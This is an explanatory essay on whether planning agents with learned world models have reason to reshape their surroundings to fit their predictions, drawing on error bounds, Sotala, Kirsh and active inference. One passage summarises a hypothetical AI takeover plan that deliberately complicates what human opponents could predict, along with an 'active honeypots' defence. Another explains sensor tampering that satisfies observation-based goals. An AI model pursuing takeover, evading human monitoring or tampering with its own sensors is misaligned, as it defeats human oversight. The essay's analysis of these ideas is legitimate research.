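# Do agents that plan with learned world models have reason to make the world fit their predictions?

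## How a planner uses a world model, and what it can do when the model is wrong

A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from each action in each situation. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to test a course of action before taking it, and people may do something similar. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms use internal working models of their surroundings to simulate events in advance. Around 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture brought the idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. Dyna combined real experience, model learning, planning and action in a single loop.

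Learned models contain mistakes, so an agent that plans with one will sometimes plan badly. It can correct the model, keep to situations where the model is accurate, or change the world to match the model. Writers disagree about whether an agent ever has reason to change the world for this purpose. Some think a more predictable world helps with almost any goal, and some think that to act is to make predictions come true. Others think only agents scored on their predictions have this incentive, or that a sound planner corrects its model rather than changing the world to fit it. Part of the difficulty is that everyday language doesn't distinguish several different ideas here, but the example of a warehouse robot can show how they differ.

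### The robot and its model

The robot carries parcels from a loading dock to the shelves. Its shortest route runs down an aisle that its model predicts will always be clear. The aisle usually is clear, but people sometimes leave crates there.

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next. It includes where the robot is, what it is carrying, and whether a crate is in the aisle. An *action* is anything the robot can do in a state, such as driving forward. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. Suppose that when the robot drives into the aisle, it gets through 99% of the time and meets a crate 1% of the time, but the model puts these probabilities at 100% and 0%. The *model error* is the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

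*Reward* is a number the robot receives after each step, here between 0 and 1, with 1 for a step of useful work. The *discounted return* is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting less. The first counts in full, the second is multiplied by a discount factor γ, the third by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one, and the largest possible return, from earning 1 at every step forever, is 100. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* is the average discounted return from following it.

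*Planning* then means finding the policy with the highest value in the model. The robot follows that policy in the warehouse. Since the model contains no crates, the policy takes the robot down the aisle.

A planner is more likely to act on an error in its model if the error makes a plan look better than it is. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes how a planner that optimises against an imperfect model can exploit the model's errors, giving high value to courses of action that would never succeed in reality. If the robot's model instead wrongly treated another aisle as blocked, the robot would avoid that aisle, miss a shortcut and perhaps never discover the error.

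### How a small error grows

Suppose the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step, wherever the robot goes. By a lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), the model's forecast and the true distribution of states then differ by at most the one-step error times the number of steps. This limit is 10% after ten steps and 100% after a hundred, at which point it guarantees nothing. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) proved a tighter bound by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. Each step preserves at least 99% of the overlap, so at least 90% remains after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

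Errors in value can grow faster than this, because a mistake early in the plan can spoil the reward at every later step. The standard result is the *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Take one policy, compute its value in the model and its value in the world, and compare. In the form that Lobel and Parr give, with rewards between 0 and 1:

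difference in value ≤ d / (1 − γ) + γe / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here d is the largest error in predicted reward for a single step. The transition error, e, adds up the differences in probability over all possible next states, so shifting one percentage point from "clear" to "blocked" changes two probabilities by 0.01 each and makes e equal to 0.02. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still carry much weight in the robot's plan, and for γ = 0.99 it is 100. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, while the effect of transition errors grows with its square, so transition errors cause most of the harm in long plans.

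With γ = 0.99 and no reward error, the right-hand side comes to 4,950 times e. A model that misplaces 1% of the probability can therefore misjudge a policy by up to 99, when no policy can be worth more than 100. The lemma has become almost useless at this point, and Lobel and Parr showed why: it lets the model misplace a fresh 1% at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They replaced it with a bound that no one can improve without further assumptions:

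difference in value ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − d) / (1 − γ(1 − e/2))

| Probability misplaced per step | Original lemma, γ = 0.99 | Lobel and Parr's bound, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

The worst case occurs, for example, if the robot earns 1 at every step while it keeps moving, but has a 1% chance at each step of being trapped for good by a crate. The model has no crates, so it gives a value of 100. The true value is 50.3, and the difference is the 49.7 in the table.

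The analysis so far assumes that someone has already picked the policy. A robot that picks its policy by planning in the wrong model can lose up to twice as much compared with the best available policy, because it may overrate the policy it chose and underrate the one it passed over. The possible loss is 18 out of 100 when the model's error is 0.1%, and 99.5 when it is 1%.

These are ceilings, and I would not read them as forecasts of how a real warehouse robot fares.

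The bounds also use the largest error found anywhere, but the robot's model is probably close to perfect in most of the building and badly wrong in one aisle. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma for this situation, with one term for the model's error on the kind of data it learned from and another for how far the policy departs from the behaviour used to gather that data. So the damage depends on where the robot goes as well as on the errors in its model.

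### What the robot can do about it

The robot can improve its model by counting crates and revising the 0 to a 1, or by finding out what predicts them, such as a delivery an hour ago. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes methods that keep updating a model from real-world feedback, and others that make planning more cautious by using several models or looking only a few steps ahead. None of these methods fully removes the problem of growing errors.

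*Avoidance* leaves the model as it is. The robot takes the long way round, through aisles where its predictions already hold.

*Reshaping* means changing the environment so that the model's predictions come true. The robot pushes the crates out of the aisle and puts a barrier across the entrance so that people can't leave more there. The prediction that the aisle is always clear is now correct, though the model has not changed. Each response has a drawback, whether it is the data it requires, the detours it adds or the disruption it causes to people who store crates in the aisle. Each also requires some sign that the model is wrong, because a robot that plans as if the aisle were certainly clear has no reason to respond.

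The robot could also make some predictions come true by tampering with its cameras, but this would not solve its problem. The cameras deliver *observations*, which depend on the state but are distinct from it. If the robot taped a photograph of an empty aisle over its lens, every prediction that the camera will show a clear aisle would come true, but the crate would still be there and the robot would drive into it. Unlike reshaping, the photograph changes only the link between the aisle and the camera, not the aisle itself. A robot rewarded for deliveries gains nothing from this, but an agent rewarded whenever its observations matched its predictions might gain a good deal.

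### What reshaping is not

In ordinary control, an agent brings about the outcome it planned. The model predicts that driving forward will take the robot to the shelf, and the robot drives forward and arrives. The prediction is correct, but the robot has not changed how the warehouse responds to its actions. Reshaping changes that response, so that driving into the aisle, which used to work 99 times in 100, now works every time.

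The line between reshaping and other kinds of control depends on how one describes the situation. If the state includes crates and barriers, then putting up a barrier is an action like any other, and in that sense reshaping is a kind of control. It differs in that the robot steers towards states in which a simpler model, one without crates, predicts correctly.

A prediction can also come true because people see it. Suppose the robot's forecast, "aisle clear at three", appears on a screen in the staff room, and the staff read it and move their crates. The forecast comes true without the robot doing anything to the aisle. Unlike a barrier, this kind of *self-fulfilling prediction* works only if someone reads it. It matters most where someone scores the forecaster.

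An agent might want the world to match its model as a final goal, pursued for its own sake, or as an *instrumental* goal, a means to something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, someone could build a robot that values the match for its own sake. But this would show little about robots built to deliver parcels, for which the match could only be an instrumental goal. *Simplifying the environment* (2016), a blog post that proposes a goal of this sort, describes convergent instrumental goals as ones useful for pursuing almost any other goal, so that any agent able to see their usefulness is likely to pursue them.

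A robot that values the match between its predictions and the world for its own sake has reason to tidy even an aisle it never enters. A robot that cares only about deliveries has no reason to tidy that aisle, and it would stop tidying altogether if a better model let it deliver the same parcels with less effort.

### Agents with no explicit model

Many capable systems have no separate world model. Their designers built only a mapping from inputs to actions. If the question applied only to explicit planners, it would exclude these systems.

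Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must observe the state fully. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which a barrier that nobody could ever take down would prevent. The proof also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic.

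Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can recover an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a series of choices and infer a probability from its first moves, without inspecting its internals. In the warehouse, the goal might be either to turn left now and then find the aisle blocked at most k times in the next m visits, or to turn right now and then find it blocked more than k times. When k is small, a good agent turns right. As k rises, it eventually switches to left, and a perfect agent switches when k reaches the median number of blocked visits. Dividing that number by m gives a value close to the true chance of a crate.

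The bound on the error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of goal depth. For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. For a crate that turns up 1% of the time, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Under the theorem, an agent can therefore do well on quite deep goals even if its model, like the warehouse robot's, treats the aisle as always clear.

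Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption, yet the average error of the recovered models still fell in inverse proportion to the square root of depth. The test was small, but it suggests the result does not depend on near-perfect competence.

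The theorem gives no such guarantee for *myopic* agents, which care only about the next step. A second theorem in the same paper shows that if an agent is optimal for immediate goals, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Such an agent can choose the best action without knowing how likely it is to work. It might still have a world model, but its behaviour does not prove that it does. The main theorem also does not show that a capable agent *uses* the model that others can extract from it. An agent could hold the information without ever planning with it or comparing it with what happens, and nothing so far gives that agent a reason to make the world fit its predictions.

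Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or choice, and its choices would reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also needed far fewer goals, using only those that offer two alternatives. The error for these agents shrinks faster too, roughly as log n divided by n.

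The result also holds under partial observation, even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof refer to true states and set no deadline, so an agent can do as well as possible by making one informed choice at the start and then moving at random, sometimes achieving its goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in that world could be optimal without knowing anything about how the world works.

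## The view that a simpler, more predictable world helps almost any goal

The warehouse robot clears its aisle because a clear aisle helps it deliver parcels. Kaj Sotala argued in *Simplifying the environment* that agents with quite different goals would have a similar reason to make their surroundings simpler and therefore more predictable. He proposed this as a convergent instrumental goal, alongside more familiar candidates such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Such goals let people make rough guesses about AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, even without knowing what those systems ultimately want. They also explain how a machine that isn't hostile to people could still harm them if it needed the same resources.

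### Why a simple world is cheaper to predict

The more interacting parts an environment has, the harder it is to predict. Sotala compares chess with Go, which allows more moves and in which a single stone can change the game in ways that are hard to foresee. An agent has limited computation for planning, and in a simpler environment it can plan equally well with less, or further ahead with the same amount. Almost every agent would therefore benefit from a simpler environment, since almost every goal takes some planning.

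Suppose the warehouse has twenty places where someone might leave a crate. Each is either clear or blocked, so there are about a million possible layouts. If the robot keeps ten of the places permanently clear, only 1,024 layouts remain. Planning gets this much easier only if the crates interact, so that a crate in one place changes the best way round another. If the robot could deal with each place separately, it would have twenty yes-or-no questions to answer, and clearing ten places would only halve the work.

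Sotala places the new goal of simplifying the world under either cognitive enhancement or resource acquisition. An easier problem helps a planner much as a better mind would, and simplification frees computation, which is a resource, for other uses. This argument therefore gives an agent with unlimited computation no reason to simplify the world.

He adds the qualification that the world should become more predictable in a way that suits the agent's goals. An empty warehouse would be very easy to predict, but nobody could deliver parcels in it. His examples mostly involve adding something useful, such as layers of software that hide the details underneath or buildings with a steady indoor climate.

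A simpler world may not fit the agent's existing model. If the robot removed all the shelves, movement would be easier to predict, but its model full of aisles would be wrong almost everywhere. Sotala's argument gives an agent a reason to make prediction easier. That is a reason to make the world fit the existing model only when the model is already simpler than the world, like the robot's model without crates.

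### Stability as something agents make

The idea came from research on planning in the late 1980s and 1990s. Researchers had by then rejected the assumption of a closed, stable world in which an agent could plan everything in advance, as Marks, Hammond and Converse reported in *Planning in an Open World* (1989). But agents still need some stability, or nothing they learn will be useful later. In *Learning and Enforcement*, Hammond (1990) argued that much of what looks like natural regularity was imposed, often by the agent itself, to make learning and planning easier. Hammond and Converse (1991) wrote in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* that most researchers assumed agents find and exploit regularities, but that an agent that deals with the same world for a long time can also create and maintain them.

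Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995), in *The stabilization of environments*, listed six types of stability, which Sotala quotes at length.

| Type of stability | Example | What the agent no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Drinking glasses go back to the same place after every wash | Search for them |
| Schedule | Dinner is at the same time every day | Work out when to eat |
| Resource availability | A household keeps up its stock of something it uses often | Check the supply before each use |
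| Satisfaction | People in apartment buildings check their mail on the way in | Plan a separate trip |
| Plan use | A traveller always arrives at conferences late and leaves late on the last day | Study each conference schedule |
| Cues | Someone leaves a paper on the desk to review the next day | Remember it unprompted |

Only some of these involve reshaping the world. The traveller's plan changes nothing at the conference and works because it doesn't depend on the details of the schedule, so it is closer to avoidance. Checking the mail on the way in changes the agent's own habits. Keeping up supplies, however, makes an assumption true and keeps it that way. Hammond, Converse and Grass's ideal is to keep a supply stocked so reliably that the agent never has to consider whether it has run out. The agent can then rely on a model in which supplies never run out, because that model will be accurate.

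These examples come from daily life, where people choose what to stabilise. *On the Origin of Environments by Means of Natural Selection* (Sipper, 2001) later described three simple experiments with a simulated robot. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, shaped the environment to suit the robot. The robot did none of the shaping, so the experiments don't test whether an agent would choose to adapt its environment.

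### Tasks as graphs

David Kirsh made this idea more precise in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996). A creature can improve its prospects by adapting to its environment, moving somewhere else or changing the environment. These options correspond closely to correcting a model, avoidance and reshaping. Kirsh expected changing the environment to be common because no design is good at everything. An animal built to run fast on flat ground will probably be clumsy on rocks, but if it can make paths through them, its existing design will work there too.

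He represents a task as a directed graph. The nodes are states in which the agent has a choice, and the links are actions that lead from one state to another. The task has a starting state, a goal and a measure of the resources used, such as time or energy. An agent performs the task by following a path from the start to the goal, and redesigns it by doing something outside the task that changes the graph.

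In the delivery task, for example, the robot has to get from the dock to the shelf. It can go the long way round, which always takes 20 steps, or enter the aisle. The aisle route takes 10 steps if the aisle is clear, but if a crate blocks it, the robot has to back out and go the long way, for a total of 30. The graph has four nodes: dock, clear aisle, blocked aisle and shelf. If there is a crate on 1% of trips, the aisle route takes 10.2 steps on average.

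Now the robot puts up a barrier that keeps crates out. The blocked-aisle node and its links disappear, and every trip takes 10 steps, which is 0.2 fewer than the average before. If the barrier takes 50 steps to put up, it will have made up for those steps after 250 trips. If crates had turned up on 20% of trips, the average would have been 14 steps, and the barrier would do so on the thirteenth trip.

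Whether the robot has a reason to reshape the aisle therefore depends on how often it will return and how far ahead it looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than about a hundred steps away carry little weight, and a hundred steps is ten trips through a clear aisle. Over ten trips, the robot would save 2 steps at the lower crate rate and 40 at the higher one, both fewer than the 50 steps of work needed to reshape the aisle. A convergent instrumental goal should serve almost any final goal, but reshaping the surroundings mainly serves goals that keep an agent in them for a long time. Hammond and Converse limited their proposal to agents of that kind.

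Kirsh would call the barrier *Routine Maintenance*, which means looking after the environment so that awkward states rarely arise. Squirrels do it when they clear rotting vegetation out of their burrows. He describes three other ways to change a graph:

- *Just Say No* means refusing hard cases, as a beaver does when it passes over a stream that it lacks the skill to dam.
- *Scouting Ahead* means gathering information before acting. In Kirsh's example, a lion that attacks a herd straight away can expect a payoff of 4.5, but after looking from a hill it can expect 5, so the climb is worth up to 0.5.
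- *Tool use* adds new actions. New Caledonian crows make hooks from twigs and use them to reach insects in holes.

Kirsh's idea of redesign covers more than reshaping the world. When the beaver leaves a stream as it was and goes elsewhere, Kirsh counts this as redesign because avoiding the stream removes hard starting states from the task the beaver attempts. He also counts the lion's climb, which improves its knowledge of the herd, because his graph includes how good each option looks to the agent. New knowledge therefore changes the graph even if nothing in the world has moved.

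He gives two reasons for maintenance. The first is that work done in a spare moment can save more effort later, especially if the agent doesn't know when it will next have time. The second is that a practised agent handles familiar cases well but may mistake a new case for a familiar one, with bad results. Maintenance makes new cases rarer, so the agent mostly meets situations in which what it has learned still works. The second reason is a better argument for reshaping the world than saving computation is, because it applies even to an agent that has a faulty model but needs no computation to plan with it.

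But a change that helps with one task can harm another. A stone left in a handy place saves a chimpanzee from searching for something to crack nuts with, but it may also alert predators. So redesign is worthwhile only if the gain in one task exceeds any losses in the others. When Kirsh discusses refusing hard cases, he also assumes that the creature has finished learning. An agent that is still learning loses the chance to learn from the cases it avoids. For example, a robot that keeps crates out of every aisle never learns to handle them.

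### Changes that only lighten mental work

Some changes leave the graph unchanged and reduce only the thinking the task requires. In Kirsh's terms, they improve the *cognitive congeniality* of the environment. He illustrates this with the game of 15, in which two players take turns picking numbered cards and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the players lay the cards out in a magic square, every winning set forms a line, and the game becomes much like tic-tac-toe. The possible moves and outcomes are the same, but players can now see a threat without adding up the cards.

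Kirsh also measured the effect. When people counted 30 mixed coins without touching or pointing, they gave the wrong answer more than half the time. Pointing reduced the error rate to about 35%, and moving the coins reduced it to about 20%. In a pilot study, people looking for the longest of twenty sticks took over 55% more time and made over three times as many errors when they could not touch, point at or rearrange the sticks. These results support Sotala's premise that changing the surroundings can save thought even if it doesn't bring the goal physically closer. But people have small working memories, and a computer that already had a reliable count of the coins would gain nothing from moving them.

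Kirsh's example closest to reshaping is an 18-month-old child called ZeeZee, who had played with a wooden puzzle twice and seemed to know where each piece went. Kirsh gave it to her upside down. She tried the bird in two wrong places before finding the right one, then turned the whole board the right way up and quickly finished the puzzle. Kirsh interprets this as her making the world conform to her mental model instead of adapting the model to an upside-down board. This was one child on one occasion, and she may just have liked her animals the right way up. But the case shows how little effort reshaping can take, since one turn of the board made everything she had memorised correct again.

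### Keeping a kitchen easy to act in

People also benefit from order that others have created. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), use *lifeworld* to mean an environment described in terms of the customary activities that take place there. In a kitchen, cups go in the cupboard and food goes in the refrigerator, so a cook can find them without remembering many facts. Cooks often prepare different dishes on different stretches of countertop, which keeps decisions about one from affecting the other. Most tools are ready for the next job as soon as the last one ends. A dish can occupy a bowl or stove burner for some time, but most kitchens have enough of them. Cooks also restock the pantry and put things away without any particular meal in mind. Agre and Horswill call this background maintenance and connect it with the stabilisation that Hammond, Converse and Grass described.

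These customs remove very little from the kitchen. They limit how much one job interferes with another, and Sotala argues that interactions between parts make prediction computationally demanding. Similar customs in the warehouse could reduce the million layouts to roughly twenty separate questions again.

Hospitals rely on customs even more heavily. Staff can't see which surfaces are sterile, so they disinfect everything periodically and assume that a tongue depressor is clean if it is still in its paper. Agre and Horswill note that if a hospital temporarily had no patients, the staff would still wash their hands. Staff can rely on a simple rule such as "wrapped means clean" only because people keep it true.

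This is good evidence that predictable surroundings are useful, but weaker evidence that a single agent would set out to create them, since many customs emerge without planning and a newcomer can often just follow existing ones. The benefits also depend on who is using the space. Agre and Horswill point out that a kitchen is a different lifeworld for a chef and for a mechanic, so an arrangement that simplifies one agent's work may get in the way of another's. Clearing the warehouse aisle, for example, would probably inconvenience the people who store crates there.

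### Which objections stand

Some of Sotala's examples may have nothing to do with prediction. In a comment on *Simplifying the environment*, a reader explained insurance and status quo bias as plain risk aversion. Extra money matters less to people the more they have, so insurance can raise their average *utility*, or how much the money is worth to them, even though it costs more than it pays out on average. Suppose someone with £100,000 has a 1% chance of losing £90,000, and the utility of money grows with its square root. The average loss is £900, but this person would benefit from paying up to about £1,360 to remove the risk. Someone who could calculate every outcome instantly would have the same reason to buy the insurance. Similarly, people may have reason to prefer the status quo when conditions are tolerable, because a change may be more likely to do harm than good.

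Sotala rightly accepted these points. They remove two of his examples, but the argument still holds, because an agent with limited computation would gain from predictions that take less computation even if it had no aversion to risk.

The same reader suggested that conventions and habits only reduce overhead, so the drive to simplify belongs to a broader drive for efficiency. Sotala thanked the reader and did not contest this, and he had already placed the goal under broader drives himself. Still, the point makes it harder to predict an agent's behavior from his argument. An agent that wants to plan efficiently could also get faster processors, find a better algorithm or improve its model, and it would change its surroundings only where that took the fewest resources. It would also have less need for a simple world as it acquired more computing power.

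Sotala's only example of an AI system doing this was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. He said it sacrificed points to reduce variance, choosing moves that made the rest of the game easier to compute. When a reader asked whether anyone had observed this, Sotala replied that he had seen people give it as the reason for AlphaGo's narrow wins but had no source he could formally cite. Narrow wins would be weak evidence anyway, because a program that maximises its chance of winning has no reason to care about the margin, whether the position is simple or complicated. Without AlphaGo, his case rests on people and other living things, and any evidence about AI systems has to come from experiments with learned agents.

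The claim that agents gain from simplicity holds best when nobody is working against them. Sotala himself pointed out that opponents create an exception. A losing Go player will sometimes complicate the game, hoping that the other player will make a mistake. This makes the game harder for both players, which contradicts the claim. An AI system that handled complexity better than its rivals would likewise have reason to preserve it or add more. The reader offered further examples, including encryption, buried treasure and squid ink. Some of these fit Sotala's view better than they first appear to. Encryption, for example, makes a message unreadable only to people without the key, so the sender's own world stays predictable.

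Sotala thought that an AI system trying to take over the world might want to complicate the parts of its plan that a human opponent could otherwise predict and stop. He doubted that it would complicate the world in general, because the world is already so complex that even a superintelligence would struggle to make a takeover plan reliable. He also suggested a defence he called "active honeypots", which would make the human response much harder to model. The system might have to eliminate the honeypots before it could act, and doing so would alert people.

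He was unsure how such a system would simplify the world, and he saw that destroying parts of it could make the rest harder to predict. People have studied much of the world as it is now, and an AI system could use their research, but that research would be less useful if the system destroyed the processes they had studied. Sotala observed that people often simplify by adding structure instead, as they do with houses and insurance contracts. That answers the objection for small additions to a familiar world but not for drastic changes. An agent with a learned model has particular reason to be careful about drastic changes, because its model describes the world it learned from. The robot may gain by keeping crates out of an aisle it knows, but if it rebuilt the warehouse, it would have to learn its way around again.

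## The view that acting is making predictions come true

Sotala treated a predictable world as a means to other goals. In active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, prediction is part of action itself. *Active inference and learning* states the theory's premise as "everything minimises variational free energy", which is roughly a measure of how badly an agent's model accounts for its observations. An agent can reduce it through perception, by changing its beliefs to fit what it observes, or through action, by changing what it observes to fit its beliefs.

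In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on AI alignment, gives Daniel Filan the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds but whose hand is empty. They can remove the prediction error by dropping the expectation or by picking up the cup. Kulveit thinks neuroscientists now broadly accept that brains predict their sensory inputs, but that extending this idea to action is more controversial.

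If the theory is right, every agent makes the world fit its predictions whenever it acts. Whether this amounts to reshaping the world depends on which predictions the theory is about.

### Free energy in a cold room

The *surprise* of an observation o is −ln p(o), measured in nats, where p(o) is the probability of o under the agent's model. An agent that expects warmth with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11 nats when it is warm and 2.30 nats when it is cold.

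Surprise is often too hard to calculate, because the agent would have to consider every hidden state of the world that could have produced the observation. Free energy is a quantity that the agent can calculate and that never falls below the surprise. If q(s) stands for the agent's current beliefs about the hidden state s, then, in the form that *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives:

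F = D[ q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ] − ln p(o)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Here it compares the agent's beliefs with the ones it ought to hold, given its model and the observation. Perception lowers this first term but can't lower the second, the surprise, because the observation has already happened. Action lowers the surprise by bringing about an observation that the model makes more probable.

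Suppose the hidden state is whether a heater is on, and the agent starts out 90% sure that it is. In its model, the room is warm 99% of the time with the heater on and 9% of the time with it off, which gives warmth an overall probability of 0.9. The room turns out to be cold. If the agent keeps judging warmth by the same expectations throughout, its free energy falls like this:

| What the agent does | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
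|---|---|---|---|
| Feels cold, but is still 90% sure the heater is on | 1.85 | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Concludes that the heater is probably off (91%) | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Turns the heater on and feels warm | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The agent could also leave the heater alone and learn to expect the cold. If it lowered its probability of warmth from 0.9 to 0.1, a cold room would have a surprise of only 0.11. The formula gives no reason to prefer heating the room to giving up on warmth, so the choice depends on which expectations the agent can revise.

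Kulveit explained that evolution fixes some expectations. If someone's body temperature falls, their expectation of a normal temperature doesn't update, so the error persists until they act to correct it. In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) describe a man under a shower that is too hot. He can easily tell what is causing the sensation, but he doesn't expect to be standing under scalding water, so he reaches for the tap. They compare him to a "crooked scientist", who changes the world to make his expectations come true.

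"Prediction" therefore covers preferences as well as beliefs. Filan questioned this, because people usually think that beliefs should change to fit the world, while the world should change to fit desires. He pointed out that someone who predicts a cup in their hand shouldn't be satisfied by looking at a picture of a cup. Kulveit answered that the mathematics is similar in both cases, since the brain can infer which muscle positions are most likely given that the person will soon be holding the cup.

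That explains how a prediction could produce a movement, but the picture of the cup is still a problem, like the photograph over the warehouse robot's lens. Surprise depends on observations, so an agent that expects a warm reading could reduce its surprise by holding a candle under the thermometer. Some versions of the theory, including the one in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), attach preferences to hidden states instead of observations. An agent of that kind would gain nothing from the candle if it knew the candle was causing the warm reading.

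### How the agent chooses a plan

A plan can't change what the agent has already observed, so the theory ranks plans by *expected free energy*. For a plan π, Bruineberg and colleagues write it as:

G(π) = D[ Q(o | π) ‖ P(o) ] + average of H[ P(o | s) ]

The first term, *risk*, is the divergence between the observations the agent expects under the plan, Q(o | π), and the observations it prefers, P(o). The second, *ambiguity*, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states the plan might lead to. H is entropy, or average surprise. The agent is more likely to choose plans with a low G.

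Suppose the agent prefers a warm reading with probability 0.9 and can choose between three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater works 9 times in 10, thermometer always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heater always works, thermometer always right | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Heater always works, thermometer reads "cold" at random 1 time in 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last arrangement always keeps the room warm but still ranks last, because the thermometer reading is uncertain even when the room's state is certain. The ambiguity term gives the agent a reason to get a better thermometer, or to turn on a light before looking for something. The agent can reduce ambiguity by going where observations are already clear, which is avoidance, or by making observations clearer where it is.

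In the other two rows, the agent oddly prefers a heater that sometimes fails to one that never does, because it is trying to match a distribution in which one reading in ten is cold. If that distribution gave warmth a probability of 0.99, the agent would choose the reliable heater, which would have a G of 0.01, against 0.14 for the unreliable one.

Expected free energy also needs a separate justification. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) notes that expected free energy, unlike variational free energy, is not a bound on surprise. Even if an organism must keep its surprise low to survive, it might not have to choose its plans by their expected free energy.

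### The dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation about the objection that, if organisms minimise surprise, they should find an empty dark room and stay there until they starve. Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. The sensations in a dark room hardly vary, but an animal whose model leads it to expect a rich environment will find them very surprising. Animals that evolved to live in caves have models that predict a dark room.

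Sensations that never vary can still be surprising. If a room is always cold, an agent that expects warmth with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 2.30 nats every time it checks. If the room is warm nine times in ten, the agent's sensations vary more, but its average surprise is only 0.33 nats.

Thornton thought that this made the theory too accommodating. If an agent can have any expectations whatever, the claim that it reduces surprise becomes true by definition. He imagined four camera robots at a football match, all minimising surprise but each assigning probabilities in its own way. A pink blob comes into view. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper image. Another does nothing, because it expects blobs. A third wanders off and finds a tartan flag to look at, and the last works out that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. Clark answered that natural selection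 would eliminate robots with unsuitable ways of measuring surprise. Friston accepted that minimising surprise is a tautology, much like the survival of the fittest, but argued that the free-energy principle explains how organisms do it, including why they have to perceive.

Others have since pressed the objection. *The Problems with Prediction* quotes Gershman and Daw, who asked whether someone who had been poor all their life should turn down a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so unfamiliar. A defender can reply that the person more deeply expects to be fed and to have resources, and that this expectation outweighs the unfamiliarity. Sun and Firestone (2020) pointed to roller coasters, poetry and dancing, and doubted that everything that draws people out of dark rooms is useful exploration.

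Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, replied that agents which minimise expected free energy will be curious. The formula for G partly supports them. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows how to rewrite it so that a plan scores well for the information it would bring as well as for its utility. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, explained instead that a prediction becomes a goal by gaining high *precision*, the weight the brain gives it against conflicting evidence. Some predictions about the body's needs have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers.

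But *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that if optimistic expectations explain why agents leave the dark room, they would explain equally well why an agent sought one out. Klein makes a related complaint by analogy with linguistics, where a theory of syntax can fit all the data and still be wrong about how the brain produces sentences.

Friston's reply defeats the original objection by putting the agent's goals into its model. It therefore predicts specific behaviour only to the extent that someone has independently shown what the agent expects. Without those fixed expectations, the dark room becomes attractive again. Kulveit told Filan that an active inference system with no built-in preferences would explore a little and then basically try to make its environment more predictable. That would be close to reshaping the world for its own sake. Reinforcement learning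 agents that are penalised for surprise are the nearest thing to a test of this idea.

### Agents that wear paths

People who cut across a park leave a faint track, which attracts more walkers and becomes a path. Bruineberg and colleagues simulated this in a maze of 8 by 8 squares, each with some probability of appearing open or closed. The agent expected to reach a target square without stepping on closed ones. It knew its position but could see only the square it was on, and it planned one move ahead. Each trial lasted 16 moves.

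Each agent counted its open and closed observations of every square. Agents with low starting counts changed their beliefs after one observation, while those with high counts needed many more. The maze also had counts for each square, and every visit added one to that square's "open" count. If a square starts with a count of 1 for closed and none for open, it will appear open 80% of the time after four visits. If it starts with 16 for closed, it will appear open only 20% of the time after four visits.

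| | Maze slow to change | Maze quick to change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent quick to learn | Learns the open route that already exists | Learns the existing route and opens new squares, but doesn't use them |
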